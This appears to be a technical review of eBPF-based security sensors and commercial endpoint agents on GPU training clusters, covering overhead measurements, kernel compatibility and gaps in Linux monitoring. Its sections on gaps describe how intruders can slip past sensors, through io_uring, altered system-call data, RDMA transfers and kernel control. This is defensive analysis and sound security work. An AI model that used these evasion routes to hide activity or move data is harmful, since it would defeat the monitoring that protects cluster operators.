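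For simple filters, checking an event in the kernel appears to add less overhead than sending an unwanted one to user space. Houssel and colleagues ran two identical containers and monitored one of them. In the process test, an LSM program added 0.45% overhead when they attached it to that container alone. It added 0.85% when it ran for both containers and discarded the unwanted events itself, and 1.66% when it passed every event to user space for filtering. Falco's warning probably applies best to complicated filters.

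These tools have trouble with attacks that consist of several ordinary steps. Galletta describes an intruder who reads an SSH key, connects to another machine's SSH port and then starts a program. Many legitimate services do each of these things. By Galletta's account, Falco alerts on single events and Tetragon's filters inspect only the current event, so an operator needs another system to connect the three steps. Galletta's framework, BPFence, stores the history in eBPF maps and can kill the process at the third step, but its guarantees hold only if the intruder isn't trying to evade the policy.

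### Event rate times time per event

The CPU time a hook uses each second is roughly the number of events per second multiplied by the time the hook takes per event. The examples below assume an eBPF program that takes 500 nanoseconds (ns) per event, and their event rates are only illustrative.

| Hooked event | Events per second | CPU time used per second | Share of one core |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change of user identity | 1 | 0.5 microseconds | 0.00005% |
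| Process start | 100 | 50 microseconds | 0.005% |
| File opening | 5,000 | 2.5 ms | 0.25% |
| Every system call | 200,000 | 100 ms | 10% |

The last row uses 200,000 times as much CPU time as the first, although the program takes equally long per call in both. Ten percent of one core is less than 0.1% of a 128-core server, so the load may hardly show in the node's average CPU use. But if a single thread makes all those calls, it loses 10% of its time, and it could be the thread that launches GPU work.

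*Waiting at the front door* (2026), a study of network monitoring, describes a tool whose eBPF programs took about 520 ns per run. By default, the tool attaches to every kernel function that handles packets, and its overhead reached more than 25% of CPU time. When it was attached to only a few chosen functions, the overhead was 1.5%. The literature review *eBPF-Based Cybersecurity Mechanisms* (2026) reports that concerns about scaling begin above 100,000 system calls per second and affect 12 of the 54 studies it covers. If an eBPF program took 500 ns on each call, 100,000 calls per second would use 5% of one core.

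Blocking can increase the time per event. eBPF-PATROL took an average of 23 microseconds to decide whether to allow a system call, almost 50 times as long as the program in the example. This would use only 0.23% of a core at 100 decisions per second, but more than four cores at 200,000 per second.

The formula leaves out the daemon, which reads, processes and sends the records. If each record took 500 bytes, 200,000 records per second would amount to 100 megabytes per second from one node and 100 gigabytes per second from a thousand. The daemon's work also comes in bursts at different times on different nodes, and a synchronized job can amplify these interruptions. Filtering early therefore reduces the daemon's work as well as the hook's running time.

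### A test on eight compute nodes

*Securing the Soft Underbelly of a Supercomputer with BPF Probes* (Wilson, 2020) measured the overhead and detection rate of eBPF on a university cluster. The eight nodes had 28 processor cores each, an InfiniBand network and a read-only operating system image. They resembled the stateless nodes of an AI cluster but had no GPUs.

Wilson ran High-Performance Linpack, the benchmark used to rank the world's supercomputers, on each node alone, on pairs, on groups of four, and twice on all eight nodes, for 16 runs in total. Wilson then repeated all 16 with four eBPF scripts recording host-name lookups, changes of user identity, SSH tunnels, and TCP connections to machines outside the cluster. During these runs, another script simulated an intruder by performing one of these actions on each node every 1 to 15 seconds.

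On single nodes, the largest loss was 0.41% of the node's theoretical peak speed, or just under 0.5% of its speed without the scripts. Every two-node and four-node group ran slightly faster with the scripts. eBPF monitoring can't speed up a calculation, so ordinary variation between runs was apparently at least as large as the slowdown Wilson was trying to measure. The eight-node runs were inconclusive. When they are paired in the order they ran, the first pair shows a 1.62% loss and the second a 1.46% gain.

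The test is good evidence that a few well-chosen hooks add very little overhead on one node. If anything, it should overstate the overhead, because the simulated intruder was also active during the runs with the scripts. But Linpack spends nearly all its time calculating and rarely does anything that the scripts record. Eight nodes are also too few to show how a delay would grow across a large job.

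The scripts logged all of the roughly 6,900 simulated actions, but this is less impressive because Wilson wrote them to record exactly those actions. The test included no exploits, and its changes of user identity used sudo with permission. The scripts also produced about 33,000 records, many of them caused by the benchmark itself. The lookup script alone wrote 19,627 records for 1,703 simulated lookups, and for two of the five lookup tools its records didn't include the name being looked up. An analyst would have to remove most of these records before the rest were useful.

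The closest overhead measurement for GPU nodes comes from performance monitoring. In *Host-Side Telemetry for Performance Diagnosis in Cloud and HPC GPU Infrastructure*, Darzi, Pareja and Bharadwaj (2025) attached eBPF programs to scheduler switches, network interrupts and disk operations on a server with four A100 GPUs to find out why an all-reduce sometimes slowed down. Their system used 1.21% of CPU time when it sampled 100 times per second. These events occur much more often than logins or process starts, so a selective security sensor could well use less. The study covered only one node and didn't measure whether the monitoring itself slowed the all-reduce.

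### Hooking credentials instead of system calls

CSCS had less encouraging results when it considered monitoring system calls. Holanda Rusu reports a preliminary performance loss of up to 11% and says most of the recorded calls were of no security interest. The slides don't give the workload or the tool's settings.

The 11% figure is higher than the simple formula gives. Holanda Rusu reports that a compute node makes thousands of system calls per second. At 500 ns each, even 10,000 calls per second would use 0.5% of one core. The tool may have taken much longer per call, the daemon may have interrupted the job, or some threads may have made far more calls than the average. Still, 11% is in line with a result on ordinary servers. Houssel and colleagues found that eAudit, an efficient research tool that hooks 81 system calls, added 5.9% to CPU time in the web test and 12% in the file test.

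Holanda Rusu therefore built DenyRoot around credential changes, which are rarer and matter more for security. Every Linux process has credentials, which record its user, groups and privileges. When a process asks to change them, the kernel prepares a new set and then commits it, which puts it into effect. LSM hooks exist at both steps. DenyRoot uses the earlier one, so it can refuse the change before it takes effect.

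Its policy allows requests from root and refuses those from users on a block list. It allows other requests only if the user or group is on an allow list and the program making the request is an authorized service. A user who tries to become root with sudo gets the message "Cannot allocate memory", which could puzzle anyone who doesn't know that DenyRoot is running.

A second eBPF program records attempts to start programs and passes them to a daemon, which applies the policy and writes logs. The daemon can also kill all of the user's processes and sessions and block further logins. The refusal of a request is immediate because it happens inside the kernel, while the killing follows a little later. Killing all of the user's processes would presumably also end their training job, so a false alarm could be expensive.

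CSCS stress-tested the two operations that should trigger the hook most often, starting programs (exec) and copying processes (fork). With and without DenyRoot, the average rates differed by less than 0.01%, both on a system where it blocked requests and on one where it only monitored them. CSCS also ran four tests of GROMACS, a molecular simulation program, on one to eight nodes, repeating each test 12 to 18 times. Two of the tests used GPUs. GROMACS performed between 0.016% and 0.040% better with DenyRoot, and Holanda Rusu describes these as the worst results. According to the slides, the overall overhead is below 0.25%.

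The result is plausible, because a running simulation should rarely change credentials. The stress-test figures are oddly close, though. On one system, the average fork rate was identical to two decimal places with and without DenyRoot, even though the rate varied by about 5,000 operations per second around that average of 24,954. Independent runs would almost never match that closely, and the slides don't explain how CSCS paired or processed them. The GROMACS tests are easier to interpret, but they used only eight nodes, again a small fraction of the number in a large training job.

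In *Experiments with eBPF for Security*, Holanda Rusu (2023) tested an earlier version of DenyRoot against an exploit for a known flaw in pkexec, a Linux tool for running commands as another user. The exploit gained root on an Ubuntu machine with default protections, but failed once the eBPF program was active. On a second test machine, a strict configuration of SELinux, an older Linux security module, also stopped it. DenyRoot's advantage over SELinux may therefore be mostly that it's simpler to set up, but someone has to maintain its code, which a future kernel release might break.

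DenyRoot covers one way to gain root. Holanda Rusu says it doesn't stop attacks that gain privileges without changing credentials, attacks on the kernel, or the misuse of programs already allowed to run with elevated privileges. CSCS still plans to compare it with general-purpose eBPF tools under the same policies.

RWTH Aachen University takes a similar approach with its *HPC eBPF filter*, which blocks ordinary users from rarely needed operations that known exploits have relied on, such as changing firewall rules or network routes. The filter is meant to reduce the risk from kernel flaws without rebooting the nodes. The project publishes no performance measurements, but users of a compute node should seldom trigger most of the filter's hooks.

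### Meta's servers

Meta has used eBPF access control on a much larger scale. *BpfJailer* (Wisehart, 2025) describes a system that restricts which files, network connections and programs a process can use. Meta built it partly because AI training and prompt execution involve untrusted code, which shares a flat internal network with sensitive services.

BpfJailer now runs on most of Meta's infrastructure, and the company has removed SELinux entirely because it was slow. Wisehart reports no measurable performance regressions on any type of workload or server. This is probably the best evidence that LSM hooks have acceptable overhead across a large fleet. But Wisehart gives no figures, and "measurable" depends on how small a change Meta could detect. The talk's examples of demanding workloads are compiling and databases.

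BpfJailer's check on whether a process may open a file is noticeably slower than the rest of the system, because the eBPF code has to rebuild the file's full path and compare it with thousands of patterns. This takes about 2,000 lines of code and runs up against the verifier's limits. To reduce this work, BpfJailer keeps a record of files it has already checked. Ngai (2025), also of Meta, describes compiling such patterns into a form that the kernel can match quickly, so that irrelevant events never reach user space.

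*MetArmor*, by El Khoury, describes a separate eBPF system that Meta uses for intrusion detection. The system's kernel programs discard most events by address, program path or command line. The daemon adds details to the rest and applies rules, and Meta is trying to move more of those rules into the kernel. When malicious packages spread through a public software library in late 2025, Meta wrote a rule that blocked the malware and deployed the rule to every server within 15 minutes. But El Khoury says CPU and memory limits keep the system from tracking every file, even though Meta designed it for its own servers.

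### What these sensors miss

Dropped events are the simplest gap. If events arrive faster than the daemon can empty the ring buffer, the buffer fills up and the sensor loses new records. Falco checks for losses every second and can raise an alert. A single lost record can also weaken later detections, because Falco uses earlier events to track the processes and containers on the node.

Gregg (2023), in *eBPF Observability Tools Are Not Security Tools*, warns against using performance tools for security because their developers accept some lost data to keep overhead low, and an attacker could try to overload them. Houssel and colleagues tested four research systems that turn events into a graph of who did what, and in most workloads these lost 90% to 100% of the events. eAudit lost none, partly because it writes a compact stream of raw events and does no further analysis on the node. On a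 training node, a burst of file openings by the data loader could fill a buffer without any attack. Falco's documentation suggests using larger buffers and monitoring fewer system calls.

A program can also mislead a sensor by changing a system call's data after the sensor has read it but before the kernel uses it, so that the sensor records a harmless file instead of the real one. Houssel and colleagues found that 282 of Linux's 407 system calls take at least one pointer to a file name or other data in the program's own memory, where the program can change it. LSM hooks resist this much better because they run after the kernel has made its own copy. However, earlier research on Linux 4.3 found several ways to move data between processes without passing an LSM hook, and kernel developers have since closed only some of these gaps.

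A newer gap comes from io_uring, a Linux interface for fast file and network operations. A program places its requests in memory that it shares with the kernel, so it doesn't need a separate system call for each one. InfoQ (2025) reported that researchers at the security company ARMO built a demonstration program that used io_uring to evade several leading tools, including Falco and Microsoft's Defender. Tetragon could detect it only with special configuration.

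The security company Sysdig answered that Falco users can add a rule that raises an alert when a program sets up io_uring. The alert would show that a program uses the interface, but not which files or connections it then opens. *uringscope* (2026) presents an eBPF tool that reconstructs every io_uring request, with 0.7% to 9.9% overhead on workloads limited by the storage or network device. If a cluster's training software doesn't need io_uring, turning it off is simpler than monitoring it and adds less overhead.

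RDMA is harder to deal with, because training depends on it. A sensor can record a program opening the network card and registering memory for transfers, but the transfers bypass the kernel, so the records don't show what the program sent. Wilson's script for outside connections covered only TCP, so it would have missed a copy of the model weights sent over InfiniBand. The Aachen filter blocks most unusual types of network socket but has to leave InfiniBand available.

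An intruder who controls the kernel can defeat all of these sensors, and neither Galletta nor Holanda Rusu claims to stop such attacks. Defenders have more options against an intruder who has root but cannot alter the kernel. The Aachen filter stays active if its daemon stops, although root can still unload it with one command.

Meta has gone further on some servers, where BpfJailer loads its eBPF programs at the start of boot, before the main file system is in use, and the program that loaded them then exits. From then on, BpfJailer blocks new kernel modules and changes to its own eBPF programs. Wisehart says even root can't remove or upgrade the programs without a reboot. Clients of these servers can refuse to connect unless the boot files pass a check, so an intruder who restarts a server without BpfJailer would lose access to the services that depend on it.

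## Why do agents built for ordinary servers often fail on these nodes?

Meta can fit its sensors to its own kernels, but a company that buys an endpoint agent has to wait for the vendor to support its nodes' kernel. Vendors mostly develop for the standard releases found on ordinary servers. On a GPU node, the agent may fail to install, crash at startup, or run with most of its sensors off.

### What an agent needs from the kernel

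An agent attaches to Linux through a kernel module or eBPF. A kernel module is compiled code that runs inside the kernel with full access to it. The code depends on where the kernel stores each piece of data, such as the byte offset of the user ID in a process's record. These positions can change between kernel builds, so the vendor has to compile the module against the kernel's headers, the files that describe its data structures. The kernel normally rejects a module built for a different version.

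eBPF programs avoid much of this problem with BTF (BPF Type Format), a description of the kernel's data structures that the kernel itself supplies. As the Tetragon documentation explains, the loader compares the running kernel's BTF with the layout the program was compiled for, then corrects the positions. One program can then run on many kernels. Most common Linux distributions now include BTF, but whoever builds a custom kernel can leave it out. Tetragon then exits with an error unless the operator supplies a BTF file separately, which means making a new file for every custom kernel.

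Sysdig's *Understand Agent Drivers* describes the agent's kernel module, which works on kernels as old as 3.10 but needs matching kernel headers. The agent's preferred eBPF driver needs no headers, but it needs BTF and a ring buffer, which generally means kernel 5.8 or later.

Even with BTF, agents can break because the kernel's verifier changes between releases. Red Hat's *Falcon Sensor pre-7.23 Fails Network Containment on RHEL9.6 and RHEL10* reports that one such change stopped older versions of CrowdStrike's Falcon agent from isolating a machine. Defenders might not have noticed until they tried to isolate one. RWTH-HPC strongly recommends building its eBPF filter separately for each distribution's kernel, and on Rocky Linux 8 the filter loses some of its protection against network changes.

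Security settings can also conflict with an agent. Guardz's *SentinelOne Installation*, a guide based on SentinelOne's own documentation, says the SentinelOne agent doesn't support the "confidentiality" level of kernel lockdown, which keeps even root from reading kernel memory. An operator therefore has to choose between that protection and the agent.

### What happens on an unlisted kernel

Vendors publish lists of the kernels they support. Palo Alto Networks' *Linux Kernel Versions* sorts kernels by distribution, processor type and operating system version, and gives the oldest agent and detection content that works with each. Entries can be specific to a single kernel build. Broadcom's *Linux Kernel Module (KMOD) update notification May 6th 2026* (2026) added 6.8.0-111-generic and 6.8.0-1053-aws for Ubuntu 24.04. Both are versions of Linux 6.8, but the second needed its own entry because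 it is Ubuntu's build for Amazon's cloud.

Some kernels may never appear on a vendor's list of supported kernels. Trend Micro supports general-purpose kernels that its operating system partners offer to all customers, and excludes experimental, community and customized ones. VMware's Carbon Black agent doesn't support special kernel builds unless VMware lists them by name.

Agents respond to an unlisted kernel in very different ways:

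| Agent | On a kernel it doesn't fully support |
|---|---|
| CrowdStrike Falcon | Uses eBPF if the kernel meets its requirements; otherwise sends only a heartbeat |
| Trend Micro | Records processes and network connections, but not file or DNS events |
| Palo Alto Networks Cortex XDR | Can switch from its module to eBPF on kernel 5.0 or later |
| Broadcom App Control | The installer stops and suggests supported kernels already on the machine |
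| Microsoft Defender | Accepts any sufficiently recent kernel on a listed distribution; customized systems may work, without full support |

The CrowdStrike entry is based on Duke University's *CrowdStrike "Reduced Functionality Mode" (RFM)*. In that mode, the Linux agent processes no events and makes no detections, but it still sends the console a heartbeat showing that the machine has a sensor. A count of installed agents could make an unmonitored cluster look fully covered, so operators need to track each agent's mode as well as its presence. RWTH's filter is safer in this respect because it exits with an error on an incompatible kernel.

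Trend Micro's reduced mode keeps more functions, so defenders can still open a remote shell, collect files and isolate the machine. Without file events, though, it is much harder to work out which process opened a checkpoint. The Cortex agent keeps its general event collection when it switches to eBPF, but Palo Alto Networks' *Cortex XDR Agent for Linux* lists two protections that only the kernel module provides. One checks the kernel's integrity and modules, and the other protects against local privilege escalation. Both would be useful on a node where root access may give an attacker a way into the rest of the cluster.

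Microsoft's approach is the most flexible, since Defender doesn't need an entry for each kernel. If eBPF isn't available, newer versions get events through netlink, an older channel between the kernel and user programs. But Microsoft may stop investigating a fault that the customer can't reproduce on a standard system. That could be a serious limitation on a GPU cluster, where a fault may occur only with the special kernel, drivers and network.

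### Kernels, pages and modules on a GPU node

Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 systems combine its GPUs with Arm CPUs. For full racks of them, Canonical (2025), the company behind Ubuntu, recommends the `linux-nvidia-64k-hwe-24.04` kernel. The package is public but isn't Ubuntu's ordinary server kernel, so a customer would have to ask whether a vendor such as Trend Micro counts it as general-purpose. Ubuntu developers compared Nvidia and generic builds of Linux 6.5 and found different settings for processor speed and for when the kernel may interrupt its own work. Such differences should rarely affect an eBPF program, but a prebuilt kernel module for the generic build may not load on the Nvidia one.

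The "64k" in the kernel's name is the size of its memory pages, the fixed-size blocks in which the kernel manages memory. Pages are normally 4 kilobytes (KB) on x86 processors, while Arm kernels can use 4, 16 or 64 KB. Larger pages reduce the bookkeeping for programs that use a lot of memory, but software built only for 4 KB pages can fail on them. The forum post *Migrating to 64k page size kernels* describes a small program compiled for 4 KB pages that crashed as soon as it ran on a kernel with 64 KB pages.

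Endpoint agents have had the same problem. In the 2025 forum report *Raspberry Pi 5 default page size results in uninstall and integration errors*, a user couldn't install Elastic's endpoint protection on a small Arm computer with 16 KB pages, and the uninstaller failed too. According to the log, jemalloc, a widely used memory-management library, didn't support the page size. Switching to a kernel with 4 KB pages fixed both errors.

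A GB200 operator can't easily switch to a kernel with smaller pages. Nvidia (2023) says some versions of its GPU driver require 64 KB pages on Grace, the GB200's Arm CPU, and Red Hat's *Installing Kernel-64k on ARM using the command line* advises against changing the page size after the first boot without reinstalling the system. Rebuilding the agent is the better fix. In August 2025, *Change the default page size to 64KiB on Aarch64 Linux* (lexprfuncall, 2025) changed the default in jemalloc, a memory allocator, because a build for 64 KB pages also works with smaller ones. An agent that includes an older copy of jemalloc can still fail, and only the agent's vendor can replace that copy.

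Arm support can also be incomplete. According to Palo Alto Networks' *Cortex XDR Compatibility Matrix* (2026), eBPF mode isn't available on Red Hat Enterprise Linux 8 for Arm, so the agent can't fall back to it when the kernel module is unsupported. A product sheet that lists Arm support therefore doesn't give buyers enough information to choose an agent for these nodes.

Training nodes also load several kernel modules from outside the official Linux source, including the GPU driver, parts of the network software and often the client for a parallel file system, which spreads files across many storage servers. An agent may work with the kernel but not with these additions. For example, Microsoft Defender supports Lustre, a common parallel file system, only in custom scans, so its real-time protection can miss malware on Lustre when a program opens it. An operator can schedule scans from one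 node, but malware can go undetected until the next scan, and each scan has to read a lot of data from storage that training also uses.

### When the agent is the last component ready

Nvidia released its first operating system for the DGX GB200 on April 30, 2025, with Ubuntu 24.04 and Linux 6.8. Trend Micro had supported Ubuntu 24.04 on x86 processors since September 2024 (Trend Micro, 2024), but it didn't announce support for the Arm version, which the GB200 uses, until December 11, 2025 (Trend Micro, 2025). For more than seven months, customers running Nvidia's system on a GB200 had no supported Trend Micro agent.

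Nvidia's *Release Notes* show that the GB200 system used five kernel series in under 17 months, moving from an earlier series to Linux 6.11 in August 2025, 6.14 in October, 6.17 in February 2026 and 7.0 in September 2026. Trend Micro typically releases support for a new kernel within two weeks, or later if its driver needs changes. Even two weeks is a long time to leave a cluster with reduced monitoring, and that estimate applies only to kernels that qualify for support.

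A kernel upgrade can fail before the agent is involved. After a new kernel is installed, a tool called DKMS rebuilds the modules that don't ship with it, and some of these need others to be built first. Nvidia's *Known Issues* describes GB200 upgrades in which the network modules failed to build and the system couldn't boot the new kernel. Operators had to start an older kernel from the boot menu and force a rebuild. In another case, an update replaced the network software but left `nvidia_peermem`, the module that connects the GPU and network drivers, built for the previous version. The module failed to load because its version of a shared function didn't match the one in the new network software.

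Operators can fix these Nvidia modules by rebuilding them, but if the agent uses a prebuilt module, they have to wait for its vendor to support the new kernel. Until then, they can keep the old kernel and miss the new one's fixes, or upgrade and accept weaker monitoring. An agent with a tested eBPF fallback shortens the wait, but it may lose some protections in that mode, as the Cortex agent does.

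Nvidia recommends upgrading a few systems and testing applications before upgrading the rest. Adding the agent to this test would catch many failures early, including cases where the agent starts but records nothing. However, the testing would take a small group of expensive nodes away from training some of the time.

Many operators freeze software versions during a long training run, partly because any change could affect its speed or results. This fits CrowdStrike's advice, as reported by Duke University, to turn off automatic kernel updates until its sensor supports the new version. Holding back updates also delays security fixes.

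Freezing the kernel also doesn't guarantee support. Red Hat's *CrowdStrike Agent Operating in a Reduced Functionality Mode* describes systems running long-life kernels that CrowdStrike flagged as unsupported, although Red Hat still fully supported them. Agents can also expire, as Microsoft's last Defender version for Amazon Linux 2 on Arm is set to do on October 31, 2026. Before freezing either the kernel or the agent, an operator should check that support for both will outlast the training run.

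### Many nodes, one identity

Even a compatible agent can have trouble on a stateless node. Many agents create an identity the first time they start, save it locally and use it to register with the console. If an administrator starts the agent while preparing an image and then copies that image to 1,000 nodes, all 1,000 may register as the same machine. The console could mix their records, and an analyst trying to isolate one node might isolate a different one.

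The usual workaround is to delete the identity before saving the image, so that each node creates its own. This works well on servers whose disks persist across reboots, but a stateless node loses its new identity every time it reboots. If 1,000 nodes reboot once a day and register again each time, the console could gain 30,000 entries in a month. Each physical node's history would be spread across about 30 entries, and a license that counts machines might run out.

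An operator can instead save each node's agent identity on a management server and restore it at boot, using the hardware's serial number to find the right one. This keeps each node's history under one identity, but anyone who breaks into that server could copy every agent's identity. The vendor also has to support the method, or a later update may break it.

Registration may need a secret too. Guardz says that SentinelOne's agent uses a token to join the right group in the console, and that the machine must not reboot before installation, registration and activation are complete. An installation file can hold the token, but anyone who can read an image containing that file could take the token and perhaps register false machines. Sending the token to each node after boot is safer, but if the server that provides it is down, newly started nodes could go unmonitored.

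CSCS avoids most of these problems on its compute nodes. *Operationalizing Security in Dynamic HPC Infrastructures* (Basso, 2026) describes a system in which staff create and remove virtual clusters on demand, each with its own versioned image and possibly its own kernel. Scripts install the security agents when a cluster starts, but the production system covers about 30 login nodes, which are much easier to manage than thousands of compute nodes.

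### Lost records, memory and network access

A reboot also erases the agent's downloads, cached scan results and any events it hasn't sent. Older Trend Micro agents downloaded the latest kernel package at every restart, so restarting a large cluster could make thousands of nodes request the same file at once. Newer versions let operators turn this off in Trend Micro's console and put the right package in the image, but then they have to rebuild the image whenever the kernel changes.

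Unsent events are harder to replace. Sending them immediately to a collector inside the cluster protects most of them, but it adds steady network traffic and another server to secure. A small disk partition that survives reboots would preserve more, but malware could survive there too, which would undermine one of the main benefits of a stateless node.

If the operating system runs entirely from memory, the agent's files also take up memory. Microsoft requires at least 1 gigabyte (GB) of memory and 2 GB of disk space for Defender, so a node that runs from memory should set aside about 3 GB for it. Sysdig's eBPF buffers use 8 megabytes for every two CPU cores, or about half a gigabyte on a 128-core node. On a node with 1,000 GB of memory, 3 GB is only 0.3%, but these amounts can matter when a data loader has already filled most of the memory. Running the agent from shared storage saves some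 memory, but a storage failure could then stop the agent.

Network access may be a bigger obstacle. Many agents send their data to a cloud console, but compute nodes often have no route to the internet. *Pragmatic Security Audits* (Walker, Dessouky and Stradling, 2025) lists limiting external network interfaces on compute nodes among typical supercomputer security measures. Opening a direct route for every agent would give an intruder another possible way to send out model weights.

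A proxy, a server that forwards approved connections, is a reasonable compromise. Defender works with a fixed or transparent proxy but not with one that requires a login or decrypts traffic for inspection. The operator therefore has to let every node reach Microsoft's listed addresses without credentials and can't read the traffic. The proxy also has to handle traffic from the whole cluster, and if it fails, analysts lose both their live view and their remote controls. A console inside the cluster needs no outside connection, but the operator has to maintain it and bring in updates another way.

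### Containers that end too soon

A node may stay up for weeks during a training job while containers on it start and stop in minutes. An analyst who opens an alert an hour later can still connect to the node, but the suspicious container's processes, memory and temporary files may be gone. A very short-lived container may end before the sensor's daemon can look up its name and image, leaving a process record with little context.

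The simplest workaround is to send the container's identity, image, command line and job number off the node as soon as the process starts. The operator should also keep the exact image, because a tag such as "latest" may refer to a different image by the time of the investigation. These records help an analyst reconstruct what the container was supposed to run, but they can't recover code that an intruder downloaded into it.

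To save that code, an operator can set alerts to trigger a copy of the container's changed files and memory before the scheduler cleans up. The copy takes time to write and may contain training data or model weights, so it needs strong protection. Keeping every finished container for a few hours gives analysts more time and doesn't depend on an alert, but it fills disks and can leave one user's data on a node when the next user's job starts.

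The choice of container software can also limit what an agent records. Palo Alto Networks says its agent protects containers regardless of the software that runs them. According to Guardz, SentinelOne requires a separate product for Docker containers, supports only one Docker storage method, and expects container files to be in Docker's default location. Training clusters that use Slurm often run containers with other tools, such as Nvidia's Enroot. An operator should therefore start a harmless test container through the real scheduler and check which details appear in the agent's console.

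## Is endpoint detection on Linux weaker than on Windows?

Commercial products seem weaker on Linux than on Windows. The gap is now fairly small for recording events, but larger for blocking attacks and protecting the agent. The main public tests don't separate the two systems well enough to show whether there is a gap in detecting attacks. On Linux, vendors have to support many distributions and kernels with a more mixed set of tools, while on Windows they support one company's kernel and Microsoft provides interfaces meant for security products.

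### What each system gives a vendor

Event Tracing for Windows lets parts of the operating system write events to memory buffers, which an agent reads. An agent's kernel driver can also register callbacks, functions that Windows runs when a process starts or loads a library. A file-system filter driver can inspect a program's request to open, rename or delete a file before it reaches the disk, and refuse it.

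Windows also has the Antimalware Scan Interface (AMSI), through which PowerShell and Microsoft's other script engines pass a script's text to the security product before running it. This helps because attackers often disguise scripts until just before they run. Versions older than Windows 10 and Server 2016 lack AMSI events, so Trend Micro uses PowerShell's own script log on them. A vendor can also run its Windows agent as a protected process, which even an administrator can't normally stop or modify.

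EDR vendors on Linux choose among audit, eBPF, LSM hooks and kernel modules. They can also use fanotify, a kernel interface that reports file access to a user-space program and can require that program's permission before a file opens. According to Broadcom's *EDR Linux Sensor*, Carbon Black's sensor combines LSM hooks with a kernel module and doesn't use audit.

| Task | Windows | Linux |
|---|---|---|
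| Record process starts | Event tracing, kernel callbacks | Audit, eBPF, kernel modules |
| Check or refuse file access | File-system filter drivers | fanotify, LSM hooks |
| Read a script before it runs | AMSI | No common equivalent |
| Protect the agent from an administrator | Protected processes | Depends on how the operator configures the kernel |

Linux's lack of a script-scanning interface like AMSI matters less on a training node, because most training code is Python and the standard Python interpreter doesn't send scripts to AMSI even on Windows.

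Other differences make Linux agents harder to build. In the kernel mailing-list thread *An opinion about Linux security*, a developer explains that the LSM interface isn't considered stable, so security vendors have to write for specific long-term kernels. Red Canary's *Process Telemetry Data Sources* notes that one audit event can spread over several lines and that audit records lack file hashes, the fingerprints analysts use to look up known malware. Windows programs also carry an internal name and a publisher, which Linux programs usually lack. Red Canary says these labels help defenders spot a renamed system tool.

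Microsoft is moving endpoint security products out of the Windows kernel and onto a new interface, according to Elastic Security Labs' *Windows Endpoint Security Platform*. *A Graph-Based Approach for Mapping Kernel-Level Telemetry to MITRE ATT&CK* (2026) reports that developers are also bringing eBPF to Windows.

### Which events do the products record?

Trend Micro lists the events its agent records on each system, so the two can be compared directly within one product. By default, the Windows agent records library loads and the creation of threads in other processes, neither of which is on the Linux list. The Linux agent records process exits by default, while the Windows agent needs "hypersensitive mode" to do so. Both agents need that mode to record file openings, so it is difficult to see who read a checkpoint on Windows as well as on Linux.

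The EDR Telemetry Project, a volunteer effort, compares many products in separate tables for Windows and Linux. According to its description, a product earns one point for each event type it records, half a point for partial coverage or for data available only through the system's event logs, and nothing for a missing type. The published totals include figures such as 13.70, so the project must also weight event types differently. Uptycs' *Linux EDR Best Practices* (2025) lists the top four Linux scores as 15.60 for Uptycs, 14.60 for SentinelOne, 13.70 for Microsoft and 13.60 for CrowdStrike. Uptycs' score had risen to 17.30 by December 1, 2025.

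The two tables cover different event types, so subtracting a Linux total from a Windows total wouldn't measure the gap. The Linux scores also overstate what a customer gets by default, because the project gives a full point for events the customer has to turn on. For Uptycs, these include eBPF activity, access to other processes and process tampering. An operator who leaves them off to reduce overhead on a training node gets less than the score suggests.

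Magonia's 2026 article *EDR Telemetry Project* criticizes the project of that name for letting a product earn full credit for data that analysts can't use in a detection rule. It cites a major product that ranks near the top although it limits analysts to five usable events. The project's description warns that the scores don't measure detection or prevention, but Magonia found no such warning on the project's main website. Kostas Tsialemis, the project's founder, also distinguishes telemetry from detection and prevention in Anvilogic's *What Your EDR Doesn’t See...Kostas Drops Receipts from the Telemetry Trenches*. Tsialemis advises buyers to run harmless simulated attacks and check that the expected events appear. A cluster operator should run these tests on the actual training image.

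*Attack Effect Model based Malicious Behavior Detection* (2025) used reports of real attacks to list 85 things a monitor should record, then checked how many of them each Linux tool covered.

| Tool | Share of the 85 items covered |
|---|---|
| CamFlow, a research tool | 40.0% |
| auditd | 49.4% |
| eAudit, a research tool that uses eBPF | 56.5% |
| Auditbeat, Elastic's security version of auditd | 75.3% |
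| The researchers' own combination of monitors | 83.5% |

Auditbeat covered 50% more items than auditd, which suggests that much of the weakness comes from how vendors use Linux's facilities. The eBPF tool did worse than Auditbeat, so a newer collection method doesn't guarantee better coverage. The study did not test any full commercial EDR products or Windows tools.

Linux has an advantage in some research on provenance tracing, which reconstructs the chain of processes and files behind an attack. *How to Effectively Trace Provenance on Windows Endpoint Detection & Response Telemetry* (Liu, Inam and colleagues, 2026) reports that most academic work relies on detailed Linux audit data, that the equivalent Windows provenance graphs are far noisier, and that commercial EDR products record less detail. A vendor that drops events to save storage can therefore lose much of the detail the operating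 system provides.

### Which attacks do they detect?

MITRE, a US nonprofit research organization, imitates known hacking groups and records how commercial products respond. It described the ransomware tests in its 2024 round as "Windows (featuring Linux)". In the 2025 round, it tested eleven vendors against imitations of Scattered Spider, a criminal group, and Mustang Panda, a Chinese state-sponsored espionage group (MITRE, 2025).

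Linux had a small part in the 2025 round. Sophos' *Game of clones*, a participant's account, shows that the Mustang Panda attack relied on Windows shortcuts, libraries and administration tools. The Scattered Spider attack began on a Windows machine and moved into Amazon's cloud. There the attacker created a new server, apparently running Linux, and connected to it by SSH through its serial console. The attacker later installed a tunnel on that server to carry SSH over a web protocol, then used a data-copying service to collect files from the company's code repository.

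Those last steps resemble the theft of model weights, since the attacker used valid credentials and ordinary tools to move data out. But many of Sophos's detections came from Amazon's activity logs, which recorded the new user account, the new server and the requests for stored passwords. A bare-metal cluster needs equivalent records from its own scheduler, login system and storage.

SecurityWeek's *MITRE Posts Results of 2025 ATT&CK Enterprise Evaluations* reported that several participants advertised 100% detection. Such a result is weak evidence about a Linux agent because so much of the activity was on Windows and in cloud services. MITRE doesn't rank the vendors. Of the four products with the highest Linux scores in Uptycs's guide, only CrowdStrike's took part in the evaluations.

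Tsialemis says vendors had been spending too much time preparing for MITRE's tests and too little improving their products. CrowdStrike, Palo Alto Networks and Sophos have since joined PIVOT, a program run by the British testing company SE Labs (Poireault, 2026, *Major Cyber Threat Detection Vendors Turn to New UK Testing Program*). Cluster operators should ask any tester for separate Linux results, including the number of false alarms.

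### What can the agent stop?

The case for a large gap is strongest in prevention. Red Canary's *Linux FAQ* (2024) says that most vendors don't offer prevention on Linux and that very few customers turn it on where it exists. Red Canary had a commercial reason to play prevention down, because its own Linux agent couldn't block anything at the time. The claim about vendors also seems too broad, since Microsoft Defender has real-time protection on Linux and Palo Alto Networks' agent can protect against local privilege escalation there.

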